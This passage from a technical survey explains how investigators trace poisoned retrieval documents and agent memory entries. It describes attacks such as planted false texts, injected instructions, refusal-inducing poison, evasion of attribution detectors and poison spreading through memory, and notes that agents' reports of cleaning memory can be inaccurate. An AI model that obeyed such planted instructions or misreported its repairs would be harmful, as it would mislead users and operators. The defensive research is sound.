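AttnTrace was more accurate than TracLLM on redundant poison, about as accurate on joint poison, and more than 15 times as fast. It also handled an attack that split an instruction into four pieces and told the model to join them. Recall on three sets of documents was 0.77 to 0.87 when it reported five texts and 0.88 to 0.98 when it reported ten.

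AttnTrace needs access to attention weights, which companies do not provide for closed models. Wang and colleagues therefore have a small open model read the same prompt and the closed model's answer, and use its attention weights instead. In their injection test on GPT-5, this found 92% of the poisoned passages, and removing the reported passages reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. They also had GPT-4o-mini review a research paper containing a hidden instruction to praise it. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage with the instruction first in a text of more than 18,000 words.

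However, a text can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer, and a substitute model may process the prompt differently from the model that failed. Results also vary between models. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, plain average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 but did poorly on the small model Phi-3. An investigator should confirm the entries AttnTrace flags with replays on the original model.

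Attackers might also try to write poisoned text that receives a low attention weight. Wang and colleagues tested this by optimising a 20-token string attached to each planted text, to lower its weight while preserving the attack. AttnTrace still ranked the planted text first in every successful attack. Each prompt had only ten clean texts, so this result is less certain to hold in long prompts.

### Asking the model for its sources

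The simplest method, *self-citation*, numbers the texts and asks a model which ones led to the answer. It takes a few seconds and needs no special access. In the TracLLM experiments, its precision on the MuSiQue instructions was only 0.22 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.74 with GPT-4o. On false texts from the HotpotQA database, GPT-4o reached 0.88, better than TracLLM's 0.80.

Poisoned text can interfere with self-citation because the model that names the sources also reads that text. When Wang and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage." to each false text, GPT-4o's precision fell from 0.88 to 0.55 on HotpotQA and from 0.77 to 0.37 on a database of web search results. For the injected instructions, they added a request to cite the passage under a wrong number, which reduced precision on MuSiQue from 0.74 to 0.56. Newer models may resist these tricks better, but it is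 still safer to use self-citation to identify suspect entries than to clear them.

### Newer work on what the scores miss

A low score can mean that an entry had no effect, or that the model had already learned its content. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) separated these cases by training three models on cybersecurity documents and scoring passages before and after. They tested ContextCite, TracLLM and two other methods. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. ContextCite and TracLLM scores generally fell once the model had learned the material. None of the methods could identify which passages the model had already learned from. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

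The Shapley values of all the entries add up to the change in the answer's probability when those entries are added to the prompt, so the total is small when a planted text repeats a false claim the model would already make. If the bad answer has a probability of 85% with no entries and 95% with all of them, the values add up to only 0.10. An investigator who has already replayed the event with no entries will recognise this case before scoring anything. The problem should be smaller for a planted claim that the model would not otherwise make, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI.

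Agents raise a different difficulty, because an answer may come from the agent's own earlier summary of a poisoned text. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that promises a full insurance refund. Scoring the whole conversation once points to the message confirming the cancellation, which does not mention insurance. The paper's method instead repeats the scoring, working backwards from the answer. It finds the three earlier turns that contributed most, then scores what contributed to each of those turns that the agent wrote. It stops at messages from the user or the system. When it reaches a tool result, it continues from the agent's request for that tool.

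Tang and colleagues' method traces statements to their original sources in repeated steps, each of which can use AttnTrace or ContextCite. On 3,970 statements from agent conversations, it found 82–94% of the original sources, while a single pass found 11–38%, depending on the set-up. Language models wrote the reference answers, and people checked a sample. The test covered ordinary dependencies in a conversation, so it does not show how well the method traces deliberately poisoned entries.

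Cui and Liu use the wording of the bad answer to shorten the search. In the Australia example, RAGCharacter first looks for "Sydney" in the highest-ranked text that contains it, blanks it out and replays the prompt. It narrows the cause to a phrase by bisection, leaves that phrase blank and, if the attack still works, searches for another. This suits redundant poison that states the answer outright. In the attack that used Bob's favourite phrase, searching for "No idea." would find one of the planted texts but not the instruction that refers to it.

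### Choosing a score

For an isolated poisoned text, single-text scoring is the natural first step because it is fast and usually ranks it near the top. Leave-one-out on the top few texts can then confirm the result. If single-text scoring finds nothing convincing, AttnTrace or TracLLM may still find a text whose effect depends on the texts around it.

Single-text scoring also suits redundant poison, for which leave-one-out is unsuitable. AttnTrace is more accurate, but the investigator must be able to run an open model to use it. After deleting the confirmed suspects, the investigator should score the remaining texts again, because the method may have missed some copies.

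When poisoned texts act jointly, AttnTrace is the appropriate method, or TracLLM if only the model's answers are available. Leave-one-out can work when only one set of texts causes the failure and every text in it is necessary, but it misses any text that has a duplicate.

An investigator who doesn't know the pattern can start with single-text scoring and compare the highest score with the probability of the bad output for the full prompt. If the highest score is 90% and the full prompt gives 95%, at least one text is enough by itself to produce the bad output. If the highest score is only 5%, the cause is probably a combination of texts, and the slower methods are worth running.

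## Finding poisoned documents in a retrieval database

The scoring methods above work on the 50 or 200 texts in a single prompt, but researchers have tested tracing methods on retrieval databases of 2.7 million to 16.7 million texts. At two-thirds of a second per replay, removing each of 16.7 million texts in turn would take about four months. Repeated halving is much faster, but finding five redundant texts among 2.7 million would still take about 115 replays, one after another.

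A planted document can do harm only if the retriever ranks it high enough for a question to include it in the prompt. The retriever ranks the database every time somebody asks that question, so an investigator can work down the same ranking from the top and ignore the millions of texts at the bottom. The investigator should use the query that the retriever received, which may differ from the user's words if the service rewrites questions before searching.

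Deleting a text can move lower-ranked poisoned texts up, so the investigator has to decide how far down the ranking to search. The investigator also has to decide how to tell a planted text from a genuine one on the same subject. One research group has built two systems that take different approaches to these problems.

### Asking a model about each text

The first system, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge each text. Zhang and colleagues give the system the user's question, the reported wrong answer and the number K of texts that the service retrieves per question. It then works as follows.

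1. Retrieve the top K texts for the question, leaving out any already accused.
2. Show the judging model each text with the question and the reported answer, and ask whether the text tries to induce that answer.
3. Accuse the texts that get a "yes" and clear those that get a "no".
4. Repeat until K texts have been cleared.

The prompt instructs the judge to ignore its own knowledge and whether the answer is correct, and to give a short explanation before its verdict. Without these instructions, a model might reject the false claim instead of deciding whether the text promotes it.

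In the Tim Cook case, suppose the five planted texts hold the top five places. The search flags all five in the first round and clears the next five in the second, so it ends after ten judgements. If the attacker had planted 40 texts and all of them outranked the genuine ones, the search would take nine rounds and 45 judgements.

RAGForensics uses one model to judge what each text is meant to do, without replaying the failure. It therefore needs no access to the internals of the service's model and avoids the random variation of replays. But the judging model reads each text alone, and one half of a joint pair may look harmless without the other. It also can't distinguish a planted text from an accidental error, since it would flag any text that states the wrong answer.

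Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics with three attacks on three databases, using 50 failure events for each combination. Two of the attacks were versions of PoisonedRAG, and the third planted instructions to give a particular answer. The databases were Natural Questions (the Wikipedia database from the PoisonedRAG experiments), HotpotQA, and MS-MARCO (web pages). With five planted texts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. The highest miss rate with any judge was 7.6%, which occurred with GPT-4o on the planted instructions in MS-MARCO.

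The false positive rate covers only the texts the judge read, not the whole database. Since the search clears five texts per investigation, a rate of 2.7% means about one wrongly deleted text in every seven investigations, which is tolerable.

Simpler methods did much worse. A filter for unusual wording, set to pass ordinary texts, missed every text from the simpler version of PoisonedRAG on all three databases. Asking the answering model which texts it had used missed 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts.

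Deleting the flagged texts stopped the attack on two databases, but on HotpotQA it still worked for 6–12% of questions. After the deletion, the service answered 40–84% of questions correctly, depending on the database and attack. An operator who checks only that the attacker's answer is gone may not notice that users still don't always get the right one.

RAGForensics works only for attacks with a specific target answer. If an attacker plants texts to make the model give any wrong answer, the reported answer is little help in identifying those texts. Zhang and colleagues leave this case to future work.

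### Testing the ranking in blocks

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same group's second system, RAGOrigin, which uses replays to decide how far down the ranking to look. RAGOrigin divides the ranking into blocks of K texts and gives the service's model one block at a time as its only context. A judging model then checks whether the new answer matches the reported one. The search stops when at least half of the blocks tested so far have not reproduced the reported answer. Every text in the tested blocks becomes a candidate.

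Suppose a service retrieves two texts per question, and the texts ranked 1, 2, 4 and 11 are poisoned. Any one of these four is enough to cause the failure.

| Ranks tested | Poisoned texts in the block | Failure appears | Blocks without the failure so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 and 2 | Yes | 0 of 1 | Continue |
| 3–4 | 4 | Yes | 0 of 2 | Continue |
| 5–6 | None | No | 1 of 3 | Continue |
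| 7–8 | None | No | 2 of 4 | Stop |

Text 11 stays in the database because the search never reaches it. It is harmless for this question for now, because the service retrieves only two texts and seven clean ones still rank above it after the investigator deletes texts 1, 2 and 4. But it could rank higher for a differently worded question and cause the failure again. An investigator can reduce this risk by repeating the search with several rewordings of the question.

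A more serious miss occurs if a clean text masks the effect of a poisoned text in the same block. Suppose texts 1, 2, 4 and 5 are poisoned, and text 3 states the right answer so clearly that the model answers correctly despite text 4. The second block does not reproduce the failure, so the search stops at rank 4. After the investigator deletes texts 1, 2 and 4, the service retrieves texts 3 and 5, and the failure may return. Asking the question again after the deletion would reveal this, and the investigator could then repeat the search.

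The list of candidates usually contains a few dozen texts at most. If five planted texts fill the first block of five and the second block is clean, there are ten candidates. If 40 planted texts fill the first eight blocks, the search stops only after eight clean blocks, which gives 80 candidates.

### Three scores and two clusters

RAGOrigin then gives each candidate three scores:

- **Embedding similarity:** how close the text's embedding is to the question's, according to the service's own retriever.
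- **Semantic correlation:** how well a small language model can predict the words of the question after reading the text.
- **Generation influence:** how probable the same small model finds the reported answer after reading the text and the question.

The second and third scores are average log probabilities per token, so a long question or answer does not get a lower score just for its length. The third is a form of single-text scoring. The small model stands in for the service's model, whose probabilities may not be available.

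Because the scores use different scales, RAGOrigin subtracts each score's mean over the candidates and divides by its standard deviation. The final score of text u is the average of the three results:

R(u) = [z(similarity) + z(correlation) + z(influence)] / 3.

A genuine article about who runs OpenAI should score high on the first two measures but low on the third, because it makes "Tim Cook" a less likely answer. An article about Cook's career at Apple might make his name more likely, but it fits the question poorly. A planted text has to score high on all three because it must match the question and produce the false answer. In tests on Natural Questions, each score used alone gave false positive rates of up to 10–15% on some attacks, while the average of the three gave at most 3%.

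In the last step, the k-means algorithm divides the final scores into two clusters, and RAGOrigin flags every text in the higher-scoring one as poisoned. This avoids choosing a cut-off or guessing how many texts the attacker planted, but it works only if the candidates include clean texts. When Zhang and colleagues ran the method on only the top five texts, it missed up to 80% of the poisoned ones. Its worst overall accuracy was 20%, as one would expect if all five texts were poisoned and the clustering flagged only one. The stopping rule prevents this by adding blocks that don't reproduce the failure.

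When no candidate is poisoned, RAGOrigin still makes two clusters, so it would flag the higher-scoring clean texts as poisoned. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend first asking the model the same question without the database, to rule out an error of the model's own. This check recognised 97% of the errors they collected from services without any poison. Operators who run an open model can also examine its internal activations to detect poisoned answers. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that caught 98% of these answers with about 1% false alarms, but it does not identify the responsible text.

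### Accuracy, time and cost

In the main test of RAGOrigin, Zhang and colleagues ran nine attacks on five databases and investigated 100 failure events for each combination. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean candidates and missed less than 1% of the poisoned texts. After the flagged texts were deleted, no attack succeeded on more than 1% of questions. With later tests, the study covered 15 attacks and seven datasets, including a combined database of 16.7 million texts. Error rates were no higher on that database, as expected, because the number of candidates depends on the ranking, not the size of the database.

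Later tests were closer to a real investigation. RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of the poisoned texts when users reworded the attacker's question, and at most 3% when the number of poisoned texts varied from 5 to 50 per question. It missed none when someone had added ten relevant texts per question between the failure and the investigation.

An investigation took at most 2.11 seconds on MS-MARCO, which has 8.8 million texts, and at most 2.17 seconds on any of the databases. Generating an ordinary answer took about 1.3 seconds. These times are for a server with eight data-centre graphics processors, which tested the blocks and scored the candidates in parallel. Calls to GPT-4o-mini cost at most $0.0004 per investigation, so investigating 10,000 complaints would cost at most $4, excluding hardware. RAGForensics had a similar running time and cost.

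RAGOrigin also did well on a joint attack that needs two planted texts, missing at most 2% of these texts. The attacker had put the target question at the start of both texts to get them retrieved, so two of RAGOrigin's three scores were probably high for both. The third, the generation score, is computed on each text alone, so it may not catch texts that only work together. RAGOrigin may therefore do worse on joint poison that reaches the prompt without closely resembling the question.

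For comparison, the group ran ContextCite on the Natural Questions attacks, and it missed 24–36% of the poisoned texts. The group attributes the misses to ContextCite's reliance on a single measure of contribution. The five redundant texts per question probably also caused some of them.

### Why RAGForensics missed refusals

Zhang and colleagues also retested RAGForensics in the second study. It did as well as before on attacks meant to produce a false answer, but it missed most of the poisoned documents in four attacks that make the model refuse to answer. The table gives the results on Natural Questions.

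| Attack | Missed by RAGForensics | Missed by RAGOrigin | Attack success before deletion | After RAGForensics | After RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks that aim at a false answer | 0–1% | 0% | 69–98% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming (refusal) | 61% | 0% | 85% | 68% | 0% |
| BadRAG (refusal) | 79% | 0% | 97% | 78% | 0% |
| Phantom (refusal) | 79% | 0% | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| AgentPoison (refusal) | 80% | 0% | 93% | 93% | 0% |

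The two studies' results are compatible. The first, in which RAGForensics missed at most 3.2%, did not test refusal attacks. On the other four databases in the second study, RAGForensics missed between 36% and 88% of the poison in refusal attacks.

The refusal was always the same sentence, stating that the model could not provide false or misleading information. One planted text repeated the user's question and told the model to reply only with that sentence. The judge was asked whether the text induced the reply. It concluded that the text merely restated the question, and that the reply was a standard disclaimer and so not misleading. It seems to have assessed whether the reply was harmful instead. RAGOrigin avoids this mistake by measuring how probable the refusal becomes after the model reads the text, and an explicit instruction makes it far more probable.

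The first study's seven authors all worked on the second as well. They had an interest in showing their new method was better, but they also knew how to run the old one properly. A more important limitation is that all four attacks used the same refusal sentence. A judge might do better with a different refusal, or with a prompt that says a refusal can be the attacker's goal. Newer judging models might also avoid the mistake.

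*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a system called TRACE, which was more accurate and faster than RAGForensics in one comparison. The inventors of the competing method again ran this comparison. TRACE looks for the words in a planted document that state the attacker's answer. It does not need to know the answer in advance, so it could check documents before anyone complains.

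### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows how a tracing system works can try to write texts that escape it. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics with two kinds of additions to the planted texts, meant to make the judge classify them as harmless. RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of these texts and wrongly flagged at most 4.3% of the clean ones. They also tested RAGOrigin with three ways of lowering a planted text's scores, by mixing in other material or adjusting the wording. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still found nearly all the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the clean candidates. An attack on the scoring prompt lowered the generation score, but the other two scores were high enough to identify the texts.

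The attacker's options are limited because a text must still resemble the question to enter the prompt and do harm. The generation score offers less protection because it comes from a small substitute model, and an attacker may find wording that affects the service's model but not the substitute.

These results are encouraging, but the systems' developers also designed the attacks on them. The additions aimed at RAGOrigin even made the refusal attacks easier for RAGForensics to detect. For Jamming, the share RAGForensics missed fell from 61% to between 20% and 49%. An outsider with more time might find additions that work better.

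An attacker could also misuse the tracing system by sending false complaints. If someone reports a correct answer as wrong, the system will trace the answer to the genuine texts that support it. An operator who automatically deletes flagged texts would then remove good documents. Both systems depend on honest reports, and Zhang and colleagues recommend having a person check the flagged texts.

### Finding the phrase inside a document

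Both systems accuse whole texts, although the harmful part may be a single sentence in an otherwise useful passage. RAGCharacter searches for that part by blanking out pieces of the logged prompt and replaying it. Cui and Liu order the tests so that the cheapest come first:

1. Find the highest-ranked text that contains the wrong answer, blank out the answer there, and replay. If the failure stops, no further tests are needed.
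2. Otherwise, blank out up to five whole texts, one at a time, and choose the one whose removal weakens the failure most. If any texts contain the wrong answer, test only those.
3. Within that text, blank out up to five sentences, one at a time, and keep the best two for a closer search.
4. Blank out up to 12 shorter phrases, normally from those two sentences.
5. Shorten the best phrase by halving it up to six times, stopping at four characters.
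6. Leave the phrase blank and replay. If the failure continues, begin another round, up to a total of three.

The first step is often enough, and it takes one extra replay. If every step runs to its limit and each halving tests both halves, a round takes about 36 replays. Three rounds take just over 100, or a little more than a minute at two-thirds of a second per replay.

The limit of three rounds matters when the prompt contains redundant poison. With five planted texts, blanking out any one changes little, so the replays do little to show which to choose. Each round blanks out one phrase, so at least two of the five texts remain untouched after three rounds. An investigator who suspects this many copies should raise the limit or first remove the copies with a document-level method.

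RAGCharacter reports the text that states the wrong answer and the shortest phrase it found whose removal stops the failure. These can differ. The shortest phrase helps explain the failure, but it does not show how much the attacker wrote. In the Australia example, blanking out "Sydney" might be enough to stop the failure, even though the attacker planted the whole note.

Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter with five attacks, six language models and two databases. They measured character F1, which combines character-level precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1. Averaged over the models, RAGCharacter's scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin scored below 0.14 on Natural Questions and below 0.35 on MS-MARCO.

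The older systems could score low even when they flagged the right documents. If the planted phrase takes up 40 characters of a 600-character passage, flagging the whole passage gives perfect recall, a precision of only 0.07 and an F1 score of 0.125. Cui and Liu made a fairer comparison by adding a phrase-finding step to both older systems. On Natural Questions, with four open models, the older systems' scores rose to between 0.36 and 0.82, compared with 0.85 to 0.98 for RAGCharacter.

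RAGCharacter's scores also depend on how the attacks were written. Cui and Liu scored the system on finding the phrase that states the wrong answer, which it does mainly by searching for the answer's exact words. They acknowledge that this may favour attacks that state the answer outright, and that the system does not yet handle poison spread over several texts or separate phrases.

### When to remove a phrase instead of a document

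When most of a document is genuine, locating the poisoned phrase is better than locating only the passage that contains it. Someone might insert one false sentence into a long product manual or a shared wiki page. Deleting the whole passage would remove useful information and could leave the service unable to answer other questions. A reviewer who knows the exact phrase can also compare it with earlier versions of the page and find out who added it.

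If the attacker wrote the entire document, deleting it makes more sense than editing it. A PoisonedRAG text contains nothing worth keeping, and the parts left after an edit might still mislead the model. Deletion also makes more sense if the document's source is unknown and nobody can confirm that the rest is sound.

An investigator can use RAGOrigin to find the suspect documents and RAGCharacter to find the poisoned phrase in each one that reached the prompt. RAGCharacter can't replace RAGOrigin because it searches only the logged prompt, so it would miss a sixth planted text if the service retrieved only five. Before putting an edited document back, the operator should rebuild its embedding and ask the question again through the live retriever, since Cui and Liu tested their edits only in the logged prompt.

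## Finding poisoned entries in an agent's memory

A document in a retrieval database normally stays the same until a person edits or deletes it, whereas an agent's memory can change after every session, as software summarises, merges and adds entries. By the time someone investigates a failure, the attacker's original text may be gone, and its harmful content may have spread to several entries that the attacker never wrote. The failure may also occur many sessions after the poisoned text entered the memory.

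### How poison spreads

*MemoryDojo* tracks a single malicious instruction through these changes. The researchers add the instruction to something the agent reads during a task, such as an email, and then give the agent more ordinary tasks. They built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messages, and ran them on five memory systems. A language model checks the stored and retrieved entries for complete, reworded or partial versions of the instruction.

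The benchmark measures four things. *Insertion* means that the memory contains the instruction after the session in which the agent read it. *Retrieval* means that an entry containing the instruction reaches the prompt in a later session. Retrieval counts as *persistence* if the entry dates from the insertion session, and as *propagation* if a later session created the entry or rewrote a clean one to include the instruction. Propagated entries are descendants of the original poison. For example, an agent might retrieve a false preference for copying invoices to an outside address and act on it, and the memory system might then save that session as a record of how the agent handles invoices.

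The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences, each limited to one kind of work. A second model had tuned the instruction to each memory system.

| Memory system | Instruction stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Retrievals that included a descendant | Later tasks on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 63% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 37% | 9% |
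| Letta | 96% | 72% | 54% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 46% | 21% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 52% | 30% |

If an operator had deleted all the original entries just before one of these retrievals, the instruction would still have reached the prompt in 37% to 63% of cases, depending on the system. With an untuned instruction, the range was 18% to 40%.

A poisoned entry in the store may not have caused a given failure. In one banking run, Graphiti kept the instruction word for word in its record of the session but left it out of the facts it returned for a later request. An investigator searching the store for suspicious text would find that record, even though it did not affect the later task.

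The opposite happened in a run with Memora, which stores short facts linked to records of the sessions they came from. A search returned 12 harmless facts. Memora then followed their links and added to the prompt seven session records, one of which contained the instruction. A log of the search results alone would list only harmless entries. A removal test could also wrongly implicate a harmless fact, because deleting the fact that links to the poisoned record might keep that record out of the prompt and stop the failure. Working from a log of the finished prompt avoids both problems.

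### Harm that appears sessions later

A false memory may have no visible effect until the user returns to its subject. Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories about a user and then started new conversations, half of them on subjects related to those memories. The memory manager retrieved the false memory in 90–98% of related conversations but only 3–18% of unrelated ones. Once retrieved, it changed the assistant's behaviour in 42–89% of related conversations and 0–17% of unrelated ones. A few unrelated questions are therefore a poor test of whether a memory is clean. An investigator should replay the request that failed and start with the entries on the same subject.

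The date of a failure is a poor guide to when the poisoned entry was inserted. In *MemoryDojo*'s mixed sequences, the attack still worked on about 15% of Letta's tasks more than 30 sessions after insertion. Letta includes a block of core memory in every prompt, so an instruction stored there reaches the model without having to be retrieved. In the other four systems, the attack worked less often as sessions passed.

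Harmless memories that compete with poisoned ones make failures rarer but don't always prevent them. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8% and the attack never worked. With Memora, the attack worked on only 5% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of sequences. An operator might see one failure and be unable to reproduce it with a similar request.

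When a poisoned memory causes a failure long after it was planted, the failure can look like the model's own fault. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) examined 64 failures caused by a planted memory, using three published methods for explaining agent failures from logs. One method attributed every failure to the model, and another gave an ambiguous result every time. The planted text read like an ordinary company policy, and no safety filter had raised an alert. An organisation that retrained its model because of these results would leave the poisoned memory in place. Replaying the event with an empty memory would guard against this mistake.

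### MemAudit: replays and contradictions

MemAudit, a system by Tan and colleagues, takes a batch of failure events and ranks memories by combining two kinds of evidence.

1. For each event, remove one retrieved memory at a time and replay. A memory scores 1 if its removal stops the failure and 0 if not. Add up its scores over all events.
2. Link every memory in the store to others with similar meanings, and have a small language model judge how far each linked pair conflicts. A memory's contradiction score is the sum, over its neighbours, of conflict multiplied by similarity.
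3. Put both scores on a common scale and combine them as D = αR + (1 − α)C, where R is the replay score, C is the contradiction score and α is 0.6.
4. Delete the memories with the highest combined scores.

The replays take the most computation. If the agent retrieves five memories per request, 20 failure events take 100 replays, and one replay of the shopping agent can take up to 15 steps. The method's second step needs no replays and runs on one consumer graphics card. In a store of 1,000 memories with ten neighbours each, it makes at most 10,000 comparisons.

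The first step is leave-one-out, so it gives redundant poisoned entries a score of zero. The contradiction score is meant to find poisoned entries that the replays miss, but it can also flag harmless memories. The invented scores below show how this can happen.

| Memory | Replay score | Contradiction score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no duplicate in the prompt | 1 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
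| Poisoned, with a duplicate in the prompt | 0 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| User's new address, which conflicts with the old one | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary memory | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

MemAudit would delete the new address before it deleted the duplicated poison.

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA, the attack that plants records through ordinary use of the agent. In the question-answering task, the planted records were designed to make the agent shift its answer to a different label whenever a question contained the word "food". In the shopping task, they were designed to divert requests for a toothbrush to a particular DenTek product. The contamination ratio was 20% for question answering and 15% for shopping. The table gives the attack success rate with GPT-4o.

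| How the memories to delete were chosen | Question answering | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| At random | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| Most often retrieved | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| Most in conflict with their nearest neighbours | 58.0% | 78.3% |
| Replay score only | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| Contradiction graph only | 46.0% | 47.2% |
| MemAudit, both scores | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Random deletion and the two simple rules below it removed as many memories as MemAudit did, so MemAudit's advantage came from which memories it removed. MemAudit also reduced the attack's success rate to zero in three of the four tests with other models. In the fourth, DeepSeek on question answering, 10% of attacks still worked. These rates do not measure how many harmless memories MemAudit also deleted.

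### Where MemAudit breaks down

MemAudit failed abruptly when Tan and colleagues planted more poison. In question answering, when they raised the contamination ratio from 20% to 25%, the attack's success rate after deletion rose from zero to 60% with GPT-4o, 40% with GPT-4o-mini and 70% with DeepSeek. In shopping, when they raised the ratio from 15% to 24%, it rose from zero to between 80% and 87%.

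They attribute the collapse to redundant poison, which the replay score misses. The planted memories also agree with one another, so they look less out of place among their neighbours.

This explanation fits the method's known weakness, but it may not account for such a sudden change. If five memories were retrieved at random, the chance of getting at least two poisoned ones would rise only from 26% to 37% as contamination went from 20% to 25%. Retrieval is not random, and MINJA's records resemble the target requests, so the true chances are probably higher at both levels. A fixed limit on deletions would produce a sharp change, because any poisoned entries beyond the limit would stay in the store.

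The results also depend heavily on the weight α. Values of 0 and 1 correspond to using one score alone.

| Weight on the replay score (α) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, GPT-4o | 46% | 43% | 34% | 0% | 29% | 32% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 47% | 41% | 36% | 0% | 31% | 48% |

The attack never works at a weight of 0.6, but it works about 30% of the time at the settings on either side. One would expect a more gradual improvement if the two scores simply complemented each other. An operator cannot tell in advance whether 0.6 suits a different store, and would need to test on known attacks to find a better value.

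The DeepSeek results also contain a discrepancy. For question answering at 20% contamination, the success rate after deletion is 10% in the main comparison but 0% in the comparison of contamination ratios. The difference is small, but it makes the exact zeros less certain. The paper also lists the same success rate before deletion at every contamination ratio, so its figures for heavily poisoned stores do not show how much the deletions helped.

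All the experiments used MINJA, whose records share a single rule. Other attacks may leave fewer signs. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has 1,227 test cases, which according to *MemoryDojo* include records that become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together. Leave-one-out can find such records, but a contradiction check may find nothing wrong with any of them.

MemAudit's ranking is therefore best used as a list of entries to investigate. An investigator who suspects redundant poisoned entries can add an inclusion test for each retrieved memory. With five memories per event, this only doubles the number of replays. Above the point of collapse, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory or cleaning all of it.

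### Deleting everything from a bad source

An operator who knows where each entry came from may not need to test entries one at a time. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a common format for memory operations that includes a field for the source of each entry. The paper also reports a recovery test on a companion benchmark, PurgeBench, which plants 30 poisoned entries of five classes: direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. It scores each clean-up procedure as

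score = H(E, U) × R,

where E measures how much poison the procedure removed, U how much useful memory it kept, and R how well the store resisted the poison's return. H is the harmonic mean, which is low if either of its two values is low. Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because U is zero.

The best of seven procedures, which deleted every entry from an untrusted source, scored 0.64. It removed the poison in four of the classes but none of the entangled entries. If the classes are equal in size, E was 0.8 and the highest possible score was 0.89, so the procedure must also have deleted useful entries or let some poison return. A set of detectors scored only 0.036. They search for typical attack wording and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible false statements.

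An entangled entry is a legitimate memory from a trusted source with a malicious instruction inside it. For example, a correct note of a client's opening hours might end with an instruction to send the client's invoices to an outside address. The only automatic procedures that removed any of these entries were destructive ones, such as wiping the store. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets suspected cases aside for a person to review. RAGCharacter's phrase search could help the reviewer find the instruction, although Cui and Liu tested it on retrieved documents rather than memories.

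These results show that source labels are valuable when they are accurate. They are less informative about attacks such as MINJA, in which the agent itself writes every poisoned entry. The test is also small, and Munirathinam acknowledges writing both the benchmark and the software.

Some memory systems make even a known bad entry hard to remove. Munirathinam found that Cognee does not give outside software a usable identifier for each record, so an operator cannot delete records individually through the interface. An investigator can still run removal tests on Cognee by cutting text from the saved prompt.

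### Following an entry's descendants

Deleting a poisoned entry often leaves its effects behind. *SkillJack* (2026) tested this on agents that turn past experience into reusable skills. Attacks through poisoned skills worked in 40% of cases, and still worked in 32% after the researchers deleted the poisoned records behind those skills. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that a repair has to trace what the agent derived from an entry.

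Write records show how entries in memory are linked. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), each memory is stored with the identity of the agent that created it, the channel it arrived through, a trust score assigned when it was written, and a list of later changes with the time and agent for each. This is enough to trace changes to one entry. To find other entries derived from it, the operator also needs a list of the entries that were in the prompt when each session wrote to memory.

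With such records, the investigator can work outwards from one confirmed poisoned entry:

1. Find the session that wrote the entry, the outside text the agent read in that session, and anything else the session wrote.
2. List every later session whose prompt contained the entry.
3. List everything those sessions created or changed, and run an inclusion test on each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every item that reproduces the failure.

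The tests keep the list manageable. Suppose five sessions read each entry, and each session writes four new ones. Following every link gives 20 suspects in the first round and 400 in the second. If only two of the first 20 reproduce the failure, and the investigator follows links only from those two, the second round has 40. The investigator may miss a descendant that contains only part of the instruction, so the other entries from the same sessions are worth reading too.

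*MemoryDojo* includes a viewer that shows the first part of such a trace. In session 1 of one Letta run, a malicious email instruction entered both the core memory and an archive. Before session 20, the core entry was at the top of the material supplied to the agent, and the viewer linked it back to session 1. An investigator starting from a failure in session 20 could go straight to session 1 and would find the archived copy there too.

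A link in these records shows only that one entry could have influenced another. When a memory system merges ten notes into one summary, the records link the summary to all ten, even if the harmful sentence came from just one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record where an agent's information came from, lists recovery based on such records as an open problem. *Selective Revocation and Replay Post Compromise Recovery of Explicit Persisted State* describes a system that cancels the later influence of bad entries while keeping harmless memories, but the operator must supply the first suspect entries.

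An agent's report that it has cleaned up its memory is not good evidence that it has. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 310 cases that follow poisoned memories as they are written, used and repaired, judges each repair by the memory's final contents rather than the agent's report. An operator who asks an agent to forget something should also check the stored entries afterwards.

### Weakening entries without a failure event

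A repair method from October 2026 works on the whole store before anybody has reported a failure. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, call it DREAM. It adds a little random noise to every entry's embedding and scores how well the entry withstands it. The score is the sum of three terms:

- s, the similarity between the original embedding and the noisy one
- a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the noisy embedding is closer to the original than to the average of the whole store
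- a "coherence" term, e^(2(s − 1))

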